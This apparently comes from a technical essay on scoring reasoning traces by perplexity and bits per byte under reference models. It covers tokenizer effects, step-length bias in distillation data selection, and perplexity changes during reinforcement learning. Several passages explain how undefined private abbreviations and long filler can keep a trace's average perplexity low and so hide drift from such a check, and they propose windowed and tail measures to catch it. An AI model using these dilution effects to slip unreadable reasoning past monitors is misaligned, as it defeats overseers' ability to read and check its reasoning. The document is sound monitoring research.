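Using the same problems for the baseline matters because content can affect perplexity more than wording does. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), rephrasing the idea in a scientific abstract typically changed its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. If that also holds for mathematics, a difference in perplexity between solutions to different problems may have little to do with their wording.

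Solutions that the reference hasn't seen and that people wrote unaided are getting harder to find. The study of abstracts avoided memorised text by using only papers published after each model's cutoff, but for a recent model, many of those papers were written with AI help. *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged 18.8% of prose passages and 12.5% of proofs in 2026 mathematics papers as machine-written, up from 6.0% and 1.9% in 2025. Its detector was set to flag only 0.01% of human passages by mistake. Suitable solutions are easier to find for an older reference, since a solution from 2021 is new to a model with a 2020 cutoff and almost certainly written by a person. For a newer reference, the best source may be old exam scripts that never went online.

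## Comparing scores across tokenizers

Reference models from different families usually have different tokenizers, and perplexity is an average per token. Two models can therefore assign a passage the same total probability and still give it different perplexities.

Suppose a passage has 400 characters, and two reference models each give it a total surprisal of 200 bits. Model A's tokenizer splits the passage into 80 tokens and model B's into 100.

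| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Tokens | 80 | 100 |
| Surprisal per token | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Perplexity | 5.7 | 4 |
| Surprisal per character | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The passage has a lower perplexity under model B only because B divides the same total by more tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, give an extreme case in which an untrained model assigns every token the same probability. Its perplexity equals its vocabulary size, so a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1,000 and one with 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000, though neither has learned anything.

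Real tokenizers differ enough to affect perplexity comparisons. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured the average number of bytes per token for 80 models. (An unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte.) The averages ranged from 3.14 to 3.86 on mathematics papers and from 1.88 to 4.17 on non-English encyclopedia articles. If every model gave these texts 0.6 bits of surprisal per byte, the perplexities would range from 3.7 to 5.0 on the papers and from 2.2 to 5.7 on the articles.

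### Bits per byte and bits per character

The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If S is the total surprisal in bits, and the text has T tokens, B bytes and C characters, then

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{S}{B}=\frac{T}{B}\log_2 \mathrm{PPL},\qquad \text{bits per character}=\frac{S}{C}$$

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion, starting from the average surprisal in nats and dividing by ln 2 to get bits.

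The token and byte counts should come from the text that was scored. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) converts scores on English web pages by treating 1,732 tokens as equivalent to 8,192 bytes, or 4.73 bytes per token. At that ratio, a perplexity of 10 converts to 0.70 bits per byte. At 3.58 bytes per token, the median for mathematics papers in *Uncheatable Eval*, the same perplexity converts to 0.93. Using the web-page ratio for a mathematical trace would therefore understate its bits per byte by about a quarter, making the trace look more predictable than it is.

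The formula also requires the perplexity pooled over all tokens. A mean of per-trace perplexities can't be converted, because the number of bytes per token varies from trace to trace.

Some papers convert the result back into a perplexity. *zip2zip* (2025) reports byte-level perplexity, which is ordinary perplexity raised to the power of 1/(bytes per token). This puts the scores in a narrow range. One model's score on a multilingual web corpus rose from 1.88 to 2.00 after the paper's method changed the model's tokenization. At four bytes per token, that is a rise in ordinary perplexity from 12.5 to 16.

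Dividing a trace's perplexity by the human average under the same reference, as suggested earlier, doesn't remove the tokenizer's effect. Suppose a trace has 0.1 more bits per byte than human solutions under each of two references. If the first reference's tokenizer averages 3.1 bytes per token on both texts and the second's averages 3.9, the perplexity ratios are 1.24 and 1.31. Subtracting the human average in bits per byte from the trace's score gives 0.1 in both cases.

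### What the conversion leaves

Bits per byte depends on how characters are encoded. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, Latin letters take one byte and Chinese characters take three or four (Meister, 2026, *TokEval*). Suppose a 100-character Chinese passage and its 300-character English translation each have 300 bits of surprisal. If each Chinese character takes three bytes, both passages have 1 bit per byte, but the Chinese one has 3 bits per character and the English one has 1. Neither unit is neutral between languages. For translations of the same text, Meister recommends using lines as the unit, since both versions have the same number. The equivalent for traces would be total surprisal per solution.

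The same problem can arise within one language. A policy might switch from writing \theta, which takes six bytes, to writing θ, which takes two. If the reference model assigns 3 bits of surprisal to each, the symbol's score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 bits per byte. Neither bytes nor characters are an ideal unit of length in this case, because \theta is also six characters and θ is one.

Perplexity and bits per byte can disagree even under a single tokenizer. In *Uncheatable Eval*, the median token covered 4.78 bytes in computer science papers and 3.58 in mathematics papers. At those ratios, a computer science passage with 2.4 bits per token would have a perplexity of 5.3 and 0.50 bits per byte. A mathematics passage with 2 bits per token would have a lower perplexity, 4, but more bits per byte, 0.56. The two scores could therefore move in opposite directions when a policy starts writing more notation.

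Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. Tokenizers typically build their vocabularies by merging sequences of bytes that often occur together, so common words become single tokens. A model that picks tokens at random will therefore produce common words more often than one that picks bytes at random. For untrained models on English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte because one tokenizer allows tokens that span several words.

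They also prove that no score can have all three of these properties when untrained models make different predictions:

- with the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of texts gets the best expected score
- two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split it
- untrained models tie

To see why, suppose that texts come from untrained model 1. Another model with model 1's tokenizer could copy the predictions of untrained model 2. Model 1 must score better than this copy by the first property, and the copy must score the same as model 2 by the second. Model 1 therefore scores better than model 2, which violates the third property.

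Bits per byte has the first two properties. It is a reasonable choice for scoring traces, where the reference models are trained and the total probability of the text is what matters, but using it means the tokenizer is part of the reference.

Training doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimated how a string's probability changes when the tokenizer stores it as one token instead of splitting it in two. In models with 850 million parameters, storing the string as one token raised its log-probability by about 1 nat, making it roughly 2.7 times as likely. A technical term may therefore seem less natural under a model whose tokenizer splits it than under one whose tokenizer stores it whole, even if both models were trained on the same text.

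The remaining differences come from what the models learned in training, and no choice of denominator removes them. *Ask a Local* (2025) looks for factual errors by comparing several models. It rescales each model's word perplexities so that those in the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ignoring up to the first five tokens of the question because they often have unusually high perplexities. Trace scorers could do the same, since every reference model is given the same question, but a set of human solutions is a better baseline because a mathematics question may contain only 40 words.

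### One string, many tokenizations

Both perplexity and bits per byte are normally calculated from the probability of one sequence of tokens, although a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several sequences for the same string. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be tokenized as cab, ca+b, c+ab or c+a+b. If a model gives these four sequences probabilities of 0.1, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0001, the string's probability is their sum, 0.1031, and its surprisal is 3.28 bits. The standard calculation uses only the tokenizer's default sequence, here the single token, and gets 3.32 bits. It can only overstate the surprisal, because the other sequences add probability.

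The number of token sequences that encode a text grows exponentially with its length, so researchers estimate the sum of their probabilities by sampling. They draw tokenizations from a convenient distribution, divide each one's probability under the model by its probability of being drawn, and average the results.

In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) measured how counting more tokenizations changes the perplexity of models trained on English and German news. Perplexity fell by about 0.1% on English news from the training set, 0.9% on German web pages and up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. The effect tended to be larger where the tokenizer's split of the text was less certain.

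Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and a multilingual model, BLOOM, and measured the change in total surprisal rather than perplexity. The change was below 0.5% in most cases. It was largest under GPT-2, at 2.0% for transcribed speeches and 1.6% for Twitter posts. Under BLOOM, it reached 1.3% for Basque, 1.0% for C++ code and 0.6% for Python code. Long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" were the most likely to have probable alternative tokenizations. Cao and Rimell's percentages are on a different scale because they measure changes in perplexity. Their 1.9% fall on scientific abstracts is a fall of under 0.4% in total surprisal.

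*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the default sequence is usually the most probable one and that its probability is very close to that of the whole string, so the correction isn't worth computing for most traces. At 2 bits per token, a 1% reduction in surprisal would lower perplexity from 4.00 to 3.94.

### Where a word ends

Two reference models with different tokenizers can also be compared word by word, by adding up the surprisals of the tokens in each word. But most current tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word, so the surprisal of the first word's ending is counted in the next token rather than in the first word's total.

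Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, illustrate this with "She saw the mark". The token for "mark" could also be the start of "marker" or "marked", so its probability is too high for the word "mark" alone. Their correction is

$$p(\text{word})=p(\text{its tokens})\times\frac{p(\text{new word starts after it})}{p(\text{new word starts before it})}$$

Suppose the token "mark" has a probability of 0.05, a new word follows "mark" with probability 0.8, and a new word follows "the" with probability 0.99. The word's probability is then 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.99 ≈ 0.040, and its surprisal rises from 4.32 to 4.63 bits.

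Oh and Schuler (2024) independently proposed the same correction in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. They compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so without the correction "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even though "matron" makes far more sense here. Part of the improbability of "mat" is instead counted toward the next word, "in", which GPT-2 gives a lower probability because "ron" is a likely continuation.

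The correction had a small effect on reading-time research. Pimentel and Meister found that it increased surprisal's contribution to predicting reading times by 1.5% or less on three English datasets and by 3% to 8% on a fourth. Oh and Schuler, using different regressions, found that it made the predictions slightly worse. The correction also shortened the delays that GPT-2 predicts after one kind of garden-path sentence, which were already far too short.

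The correction hardly changes a whole trace's score. It moves surprisal from one word to its neighbour, so the changes cancel in the total, except for the probability of the final boundary. It matters more if a researcher scores prose and notation separately, because surprisal can then move between the two groups wherever a word is next to a symbol.

### Decoding a trace and tokenizing it again

To score a policy's trace with an unrelated reference model, a researcher decodes the trace's tokens into text and runs the reference model's tokenizer on it. Even if both models use the same tokenizer, the reference model may receive different tokens from those the policy generated, because a policy can write "The" as "T" followed by "he", while the tokenizer always encodes it as one token.

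Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding a solution and encoding it again with the same tokenizer changes its tokens. They sampled 2,048 solutions from each of four models in three settings: three-digit addition, and grade-school word problems with and without a chat template. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the tokens changed in 4.1% of solutions to the word problems without the template and 5.2% with it. For every other combination of model and setting, the share was at most 0.39%.

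The solutions that changed differed by only 2.6 tokens on average, and no more than 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Of the 274 altered stretches, 201 merged tokens that the policy had generated separately, 65 moved a boundary, as when H+AVING became HAV+ING, and only 8 split a token.

With 0.08% of tokens affected, even a 10-bit change in surprisal at each one would change the average by 0.008 bits per token and the perplexity by about 0.6%.

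Dong and Qin studied short solutions to easy problems, though. Training can give traces the idiosyncratic vocabulary that Sullivan and Koller describe, and such words are less likely to have tokens of their own. An invented abbreviation, for example, may well be split one way after a space and another way after a bracket. Cao and Rimell's results suggest that its earlier appearances would then do less to lower its surprisal under the reference model. In scientific abstracts, they found that a word's surprisal averaged 9.94 at its first appearance, 3.97 when it reappeared as the same tokens, and 14.93 when it reappeared as different tokens. Models evidently copy tokens more easily than they recognise spellings. The experiment used randomly sampled splits, many of them improbable in themselves, so it exaggerates the effect a normal tokenizer would have.

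Token boundaries around symbols and digits can cause problems. Some tokenizers fuse an operator with its neighbour, so Meister's suite of tokenizer tests measures how often operators stay separate. Dong and Qin studied worked solutions where a calculator inserts its results, and compared encoding the inserted result separately from the text before it with encoding the two together. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because an equals sign merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it. Meister also measures whether a tokenizer groups digits by place value. A tokenizer could split 1234567 by place value into 1, 234 and 567, or from the left into 123, 456 and 7, and the split affects how predictable each group is.

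Many tokenizers split rare characters into individual bytes, so one character can take several tokens. As with numbers split into digits, the extra tokens can lower perplexity even if total surprisal, and therefore bits per byte, stays the same.

Separating the trace from the final answer creates another boundary. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) found that the closing bracket of the tag before the answer could be tokenized differently depending on what followed it, so it ends the trace just before the bracket. A scorer can instead tokenize the full response once, then use character positions to decide which tokens belong to the trace.

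If the policy and the reference share a tokenizer, the researcher could skip decoding and score the policy's original tokens. Many training systems already store them. *ProRL Agent* (2026), for example, passes token IDs through its whole pipeline to avoid retokenizing. But if the score is meant to measure naturalness, it should use the decoded text and the default tokenization, because the reference may react to an unusual split that people reading the text can't see. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models did no better than chance at telling an unusual split of a correctly spelled word from a real misspelling.

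The original tokens are better for estimating the divergence between policy and reference, because both models must assign probabilities to the same sequence. If the tokenizers differ, a researcher can still subtract the policy's total surprisal on each trace from the reference's total, because both totals approximate the surprisal of the same text. Subtracting per-token averages would be wrong. The lower-noise estimator that compares full next-token distributions can't be used, because the models have different vocabularies.

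### What to report

Others can compare a score only if it is reported with the tokenizer, the total surprisal and its unit, the number of tokens, and the number of bytes. If the passage in the first example is plain English, the entry for model A would give its tokenizer's name and version, 200 bits, 80 tokens and 400 bytes. A reader can calculate the perplexity of 5.7 and the 0.5 bits per byte from these figures, but couldn't recover the other figures from the perplexity alone. The number of characters is also worth reporting for traces with many non-Latin characters.

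All the counts must cover the same stretch of text. If the scorer leaves out the first token, the byte count must exclude that token's bytes too. The byte count should come from the original trace, because some software changes the spacing when it decodes tokens. Publishing the figures for each trace, as well as for the whole sample, lets other researchers choose between a pooled average and a mean over traces.

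## How trace length and step length affect the average

Two traces with equally ordinary wording can differ in perplexity because one is longer or has longer steps. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which researchers train a small "student" model on traces that larger "teacher" models wrote. Some researchers pick the traces with the highest average log-probability, and therefore the lowest perplexity, under the student. Researchers who study training data call this average log-probability "naturalness".

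These experiments measure how many problems the student solves after training, not how easily people can read the traces. A trace that teaches a model well could still be hard for a person to follow. But the experiments also show how length affects the average, which matters for any use of the score.

### Total probability and average probability

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposed GRAPE, which the later studies build on. GRAPE collects several models' responses to each instruction and trains the student on the response it already gives the highest probability. Training on familiar text should disturb less of what the student learned in pretraining. In tests on coding and mathematics, students trained this way scored up to 13.8 percentage points higher than students trained only on responses from the strongest model in the pool.

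Zhang and colleagues describe ranking responses by their total probability, while the later studies use the average per token, which can rank traces differently. Suppose a 1,000-token trace averages 0.5 nats of surprisal per token, for a total of 500 nats, and a 1,500-token trace averages 0.4, for a total of 600. The shorter trace ranks higher by total probability, but the longer one has the better average.

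The score still depends on length after dividing by the number of tokens, because length affects the mixture of easy and hard tokens. A trace with longer steps has fewer step openings, which are hard to predict, and a longer trace has more tokens that come after plenty of helpful context.

### Why longer steps score better

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* tested four selection rules on 800 mathematics problems. Four reasoning models each wrote five traces per problem, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored all 16,000. Each rule then picked five of the 20 traces for each problem. The rules were the highest average log-probability, the lowest perplexity, the lowest entropy and the highest "local" average, which scores each step separately. (The first two are really the same rule.)

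Every rule preferred traces with longer steps. In the traces that the rules passed over, steps averaged about 30 tokens.

The paper attributes this to the first token of a step, which is usually improbable because it often determines where the reasoning goes next. In a longer step, that token has less effect on the average. Two steps from the earlier table show this. The 8-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has a total negative log-probability of 17.23 nats, so its average log-probability is −2.15. The 67-token step that also begins with "But again" averages −0.41, because its improbable first token is averaged with 66 other tokens instead of 7.

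Without their first tokens, the two steps average −1.51 and −0.33. The gap between them shrinks from 1.74 to 1.17 nats, so the first token accounts for only about a third of it. In both steps of this pair, the second token, "again", is also improbable, and leaving it out too would reduce the gap to 0.74 nats.

The same dilution can change a whole trace's perplexity. Suppose the first token of every step has a surprisal of 6 nats and every other token has 0.5. A step of n tokens averages 0.5 + 5.5/n nats per token, so the perplexity is 2.86 with 10-token steps and 1.84 with 50-token steps. A policy that started writing longer steps could therefore lower its perplexity by more than a third without making its step openings or its other tokens any more predictable.

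### Two corrections for step length

Let Z be the number of steps divided by the number of tokens. A trace's average log-probability is then exactly

$$\bar s = Z\,\bar s_{\text{first}} + (1-Z)\,\bar s_{\text{rest}}$$

where the two terms on the right use the averages for first tokens and for all other tokens. The simpler correction, ASLEC-DROP, ranks traces by the average for the other tokens alone.

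The second correction, ASLEC-CASL, keeps the first tokens but tries to remove the effect of how many there are. It fits a linear regression that predicts the average log-probability from the two averages and Z, then subtracts the regression's Z term. For the full set of traces, the coefficient on Z was −0.68. A trace with 20-token steps has a Z of 0.05 and one with 50-token steps has a Z of 0.02, so the correction moves their scores only 0.02 nats closer together.

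The researchers then trained four students on the traces that each method chose. These are the average scores, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Student | Highest average | Highest local average | ASLEC-DROP | ASLEC-CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
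| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8 | 30.6 | 40.6 | 45.4 |

Other results in the paper suggest why such a small adjustment produced such large gains. On MATH500, one of the four sets, the first student scored 59.4% after training on the traces with the highest plain average, but 73.2% after training on a random selection. It scored 80.0% after training on the traces with the highest ASLEC-CASL scores and 77.4% after training on those with the lowest. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the plain average's poor selections rather than from finding the traces that best fit the student. According to the paper, the older rules took too many traces from a single source model, while the corrected ones sampled the models more evenly.

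Dropping the first tokens is a problem for judging naturalness, because a policy might begin its steps with strange words. Reporting both averages would be safer. A researcher who needs one number could combine them using the same Z for every trace, perhaps the value from human solutions. With Z fixed at 1/30, the two example steps would score −1.68 and −0.50. None of these studies tested this combined score.

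Any such correction depends on what counts as a step. The researchers tried splitting traces at full stops, at blank lines and with a standard language-processing tool. The bias appeared with all three methods and was clearest with full stops.

Total length mattered much less than step length. Within each source model, longer traces had higher average log-probabilities. Step length was strong enough to reverse this pattern across the full set, where the selected traces averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rest about 15,400. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote longer steps than the other models, and its traces had higher average log-probabilities than theirs at every total length.

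The regression also included total length, whose effect was about a hundred times smaller than that of step length. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the equation above shows, the other three variables already determine the average, which left almost nothing for total length to explain.

### Scoring each step with a short context

*The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested the average on traces of over 12,000 tokens from three teachers, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Every trace reached the correct answer, so the question was which correct solution would teach the student most.

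When all the traces came from one teacher, the average predicted which were better for training. The researchers divided QwQ-32B's traces into thirds by average log-probability and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. The copies scored 32.0%, 34.9% and 38.2%, from the least probable third to the most probable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had scored 35.3% before training, so only the most probable third improved its score.

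It failed when they compared teachers. This table gives the results for a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Teacher | Accuracy after training | Average log-probability | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.9% | −0.888 | −0.218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9% | −0.895 | −0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.7% | −0.800 | −0.257 |

The plain average ranked the worst teacher first, while the local score ranked all three correctly. Both rankings were the same for the 7-billion-parameter student.

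To get the local score, Just and colleagues split the trace into p steps. They average the log-probabilities within each step, giving the student only the question x and the k steps before it, and then average over steps:

$$\text{local score}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log P\left(s_{i,t}\mid x,\ s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\ s_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here |s_i| is the number of tokens in step i. The local scores in the table are closer to zero than the plain averages, even though plots in the same paper show that shortening the context makes tokens less probable. The two columns are probably on different scales, so only the order within each column is informative.

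The formula shortens the context and gives every step equal weight. To test the effect of context, Just and colleagues kept the equal weights and varied the share of earlier steps in the student's context. With 5% to 25% of the earlier steps, the score ranked the teachers correctly. With 50% to 75%, the ranking moved toward the plain average's ranking and again put Qwen3-32B first.

In another experiment, the larger student was trained on one trace per problem, chosen from the three teachers' combined traces. It scored 72.6% when the traces were chosen for the highest local score, 65.1% when they were chosen at random, and 63.2% when they were chosen for the highest plain average. Fewer than one in ten of the traces chosen by plain average came from QwQ-32B, the best teacher.

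About three-quarters of the 9.4-point gain over the plain average came from three contests with only 100 questions in total. The gain was still 8 points when the researchers averaged over eight sampled answers per question, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having so few questions. Local scoring takes one forward pass per step, and these traces typically had 100 to 300 steps, so it loses some of perplexity's advantage of needing little compute.

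### Why the results for local scoring differ

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* criticises local scoring, one of its baselines. Local scoring beat the plain average in the paper's tests, but it still favoured long steps, and on MATH500 the smallest base model scored slightly lower with local scoring than with random traces (71.6% compared with 73.2%).

Long steps keep their advantage because the formula gives each step equal weight, and the first token is a smaller share of a long step than of a short one. In a trace made up of only the 8-token and 67-token steps from earlier, the two first tokens have 2.7% of the weight in the plain average, the same as their share of the tokens. In the local average, one has an eighth of its step's weight and the other a sixty-seventh, which comes to 7.0% overall. Improbable first tokens therefore count for more in the local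 average, and shortening the context does not prevent this.

The two studies also used different teachers and divided traces differently. Just and colleagues had a language model group sentences into logical steps, while the other study mostly used punctuation. Longer logical steps would make first tokens less important, which may partly explain why local scoring did better in the study that introduced it.

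Two larger comparisons found only a small benefit from local scoring. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers. The correlation between a teacher's average surprisal and the student's later accuracy had an absolute value of 0.49, and using a short context raised it only to 0.51. *LARK* selected one trace per problem from a similar pool. Selecting by the plain average did worse than random selection for all three students, while selecting by local scores did 0.8 to 1.8 points better.

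Yang and colleagues averaged their short-context scores over tokens, not steps. Their result and the test with longer contexts suggest that a short context and equal step weights each have little effect without the other. Local scoring may need both, although the two studies used different teachers.

Students may not learn best from the most probable traces. Yang and colleagues compared six teachers using one student and found that the best teacher's traces had a mid-range average surprisal of 0.65 nats under that student. Two teachers with lower averages did worse, and GPT-OSS-20B, with an average of 1.36 nats, did worst. It wrote clipped notes such as "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude? Not needed."

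Predictions were much better when the score also used each token's rank, its position among the student's possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. This score divides the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals. It is low when tokens are improbable but still among the student's top candidates, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.86. *LARK*'s own method, which also beat both kinds of average, likewise chose less probable traces, with an average token probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 in the whole pool.

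This is a reason to distinguish the two meanings of naturalness. A moderately surprising trace may be useful because the student can learn something new from it, whether or not the trace resembles human writing.

### How repeated use hides private vocabulary

The reference model can predict repeated text by copying it from earlier in the trace. This gives loops low perplexity, but it also affects traces that never loop, because an odd expression becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. This effect is called context adaptation.

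Just and colleagues give several examples of tokens becoming more probable when they are repeated. In a trace whose answer was 177, the probability of the last digit was 16% at the first calculation, 90.4% during the check and 99.99% in the final answer. In the deliberately wrong sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the probability of "3" rose from 4.9% to 97.7%. The same happened with phrasing, as the probability of "come" in "divisors come in pairs" rose from 27% the first time to 51% the second.

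An invented abbreviation should behave the same way, though none of these studies tested one. Suppose its surprisal is 12 nats at its first use, 4 at its second, 1.5 at its third and 0.3 at each later use, and that ordinary words in its place would have 0.7 nats each. Using it three times in a 150-token trace adds 15.4 nats and raises the perplexity by 11%. Using it 40 times in a 2,000-token trace gives a total of 28.6 nats, compared with 28 for ordinary words, so the perplexity hardly changes.

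A person can also get used to an abbreviation, but only after working out what it means. The model can learn to predict it just from its earlier uses and the text around them. If the trace never defines the abbreviation, a reader may still be lost at the fortieth use.

### Surprisal by position, in windows and in the tail

In a longer invented example, two traces have 2,000 tokens each. In the first, every token has a surprisal of 0.7 nats. The second uses ten private abbreviations, each of which appears once every 50 tokens and becomes more predictable, as above. Each of its other tokens has a surprisal of 0.7 nats.

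| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with private abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average in the first quarter | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average in each later quarter | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average with only the question and previous 40 tokens as context | 0.90 | 3.12 |
| Tokens above 5 nats | 0 | 10 |

The overall average is useless here, but each of the other measures separates the two traces. The 40-token context has the largest effect because it is too short to include the previous use of any abbreviation, so every use has the full 12 nats. (The example assumes that the shorter context raises ordinary tokens from 0.7 to 0.9 nats.)

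Real traces also become more predictable toward the end. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* divided traces into 20 parts by position and found that average log-probability rose steadily for all four source models. Surprisal therefore normally falls over a trace, and the fall suggests private vocabulary only if it is steeper than in human solutions of similar length.

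Just and colleagues compared full-context and local scoring at each position. Full-context log-probability rose through the trace, while local log-probability stayed roughly flat. The gap between them was 0.7 to 0.85 nats in the first tenth of the trace and grew by 0.1 to 0.3 nats by the last tenth, so the model seems to do most of its adapting early. The first tenth of a 12,000-token trace is 1,200 tokens long, so plots of surprisal by position should use narrower intervals near the start.

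A short context has its own drawback, because legitimate definitions get scored like private ones. If a proof names a point M on the first page and uses it on the third, the definition is no longer in the model's context. Scoring human solutions with the same context length would show how much of this is normal. Just and colleagues also warn that local scoring can't check long-range consistency. If an early step is wrong, later steps that follow correctly from it can still score well.

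Windows can also limit which tokens go into each average. Just and colleagues prove that a long enough trace can hide any fixed number of bad tokens. Suppose two traces have m tokens each, and N tokens in the second are up to Δ nats less probable than their counterparts in the first. If all its other tokens are at least δ nats more probable, the second trace has the better average whenever

$$m>\frac{N(\Delta+\delta)}{\delta}$$

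If a strange trace has 50 tokens that are each 3 nats less probable than those in an ordinary trace of the same length, and its filler tokens are each 0.1 nats more probable, the strange trace has lower perplexity once both traces are longer than 1,550 tokens.

Averaging over steps dilutes a problem in a step of average length as much as averaging over tokens does, contrary to the argument that it dilutes the problem less because a trace has far fewer steps than tokens. Suppose a 10,000-token trace has 200 steps of 50 tokens, and the tokens in one step average 4 nats more surprisal than the others. That step raises the overall average by 4/200, or 0.02 nats, under either method. A better approach is to average each stretch of 100 tokens separately and report the highest values beside the overall mean. The high-surprisal step would raise the average of a stretch that contained it by 2 nats.

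The share of high-surprisal tokens is the easiest of these measures to add, because the reference model has already computed every token's surprisal. Some evidence suggests that these tokens are especially informative. When Yang and colleagues averaged the ratio of rank to surprisal over all tokens, the average had a correlation of 0.39 with the student's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.79 when they used only the 30% of tokens with the highest surprisal. But part of that improvement came from removing tokens with almost no surprisal, whose ratios are very large, so the result doesn't show that a high-surprisal share would detect drift.

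High surprisal at the start of steps also makes the first uses of abbreviations harder to find. In all four example steps from the step-length paper, the first token was above 5 nats. If that were typical, a 2,000-token trace with 30-token steps would have about 67 such tokens, far more than the ten first uses in the table. A researcher should therefore count step openings separately, then list the remaining high-surprisal tokens with their positions. The first uses of the ten abbreviations would be near the top of that list, and a person could check whether the trace ever explains them.

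## What happens to perplexity during outcome-based reinforcement learning

Two studies measured the perplexity of reasoning traces under the base model, and both found that it was lower after outcome-based reinforcement learning. A third study trained three small models and found that, for two of them, other models had more trouble following the traces after reinforcement learning than after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are compatible because the studies used different measures, models and tasks. Nobody appears to have measured perplexity in a training run where other evidence shows that the wording drifted.

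### Perplexity under the base model

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of the two competition problems mentioned earlier. The perplexities of the trained model's responses under the base model closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The trained model therefore wrote the sort of response that was already most probable under the base model.

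The sample is small, at 32 responses per model, and two problems can't represent a whole competition, let alone other kinds of task. The comparison also covers only two points, before and after training.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled 16 traces for each problem in four test sets and measured the traces' perplexity under the base model. Perplexity kept falling on all four sets as training went on.

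They also scored a fixed set of the base model's traces with each new version of the policy. Perplexity rose for both correct and incorrect traces. The policy was therefore concentrating on a few responses that were already likely under the base model, while becoming less likely to write many others.

The accuracy figures fit this account. The smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set, rose from 58.8% to 72.7% after training. But on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

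### How training favours responses that are already common

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to on-policy sampling, which means that the policy learns only from responses it has just written. A correct response that the policy rarely writes seldom gets the chance to earn a reward. Each response's contribution to the expected update is also proportional to its probability:

$$A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

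Here A(y) is the advantage, which measures how much better response y did than the policy's average.

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a question. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.4. One moderately large update changes these to about 0.59, 0.10 and 0.31. The two correct responses earn the same reward, but nearly all the probability taken from the wrong one goes to the correct response that was already more likely. If training continued until the policy always wrote that response, the average surprisal of its responses under the original model would fall from 0.94 to 0.69 nats.

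Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 possible actions, two of them correct. When they trained directly on the two correct actions, as in supervised fine-tuning, the two ended up equally probable after ten updates. The reinforcement learning update instead favoured the one that started out more probable.

### Why lower perplexity doesn't mean more natural wording

A policy's average surprisal under its base model is the policy's entropy plus its divergence from the base model, which starts at zero and can't go below it. If average surprisal falls during training, entropy must have fallen by more than the divergence rose. The fall is therefore a sign of narrowing, and it can't show that the policy has moved closer to anything. The relationship is exact only for unmodified sampling and equal trace lengths, so it is approximate for the figures from Nguyen and colleagues, who evaluated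 their models at a temperature of 0.6.

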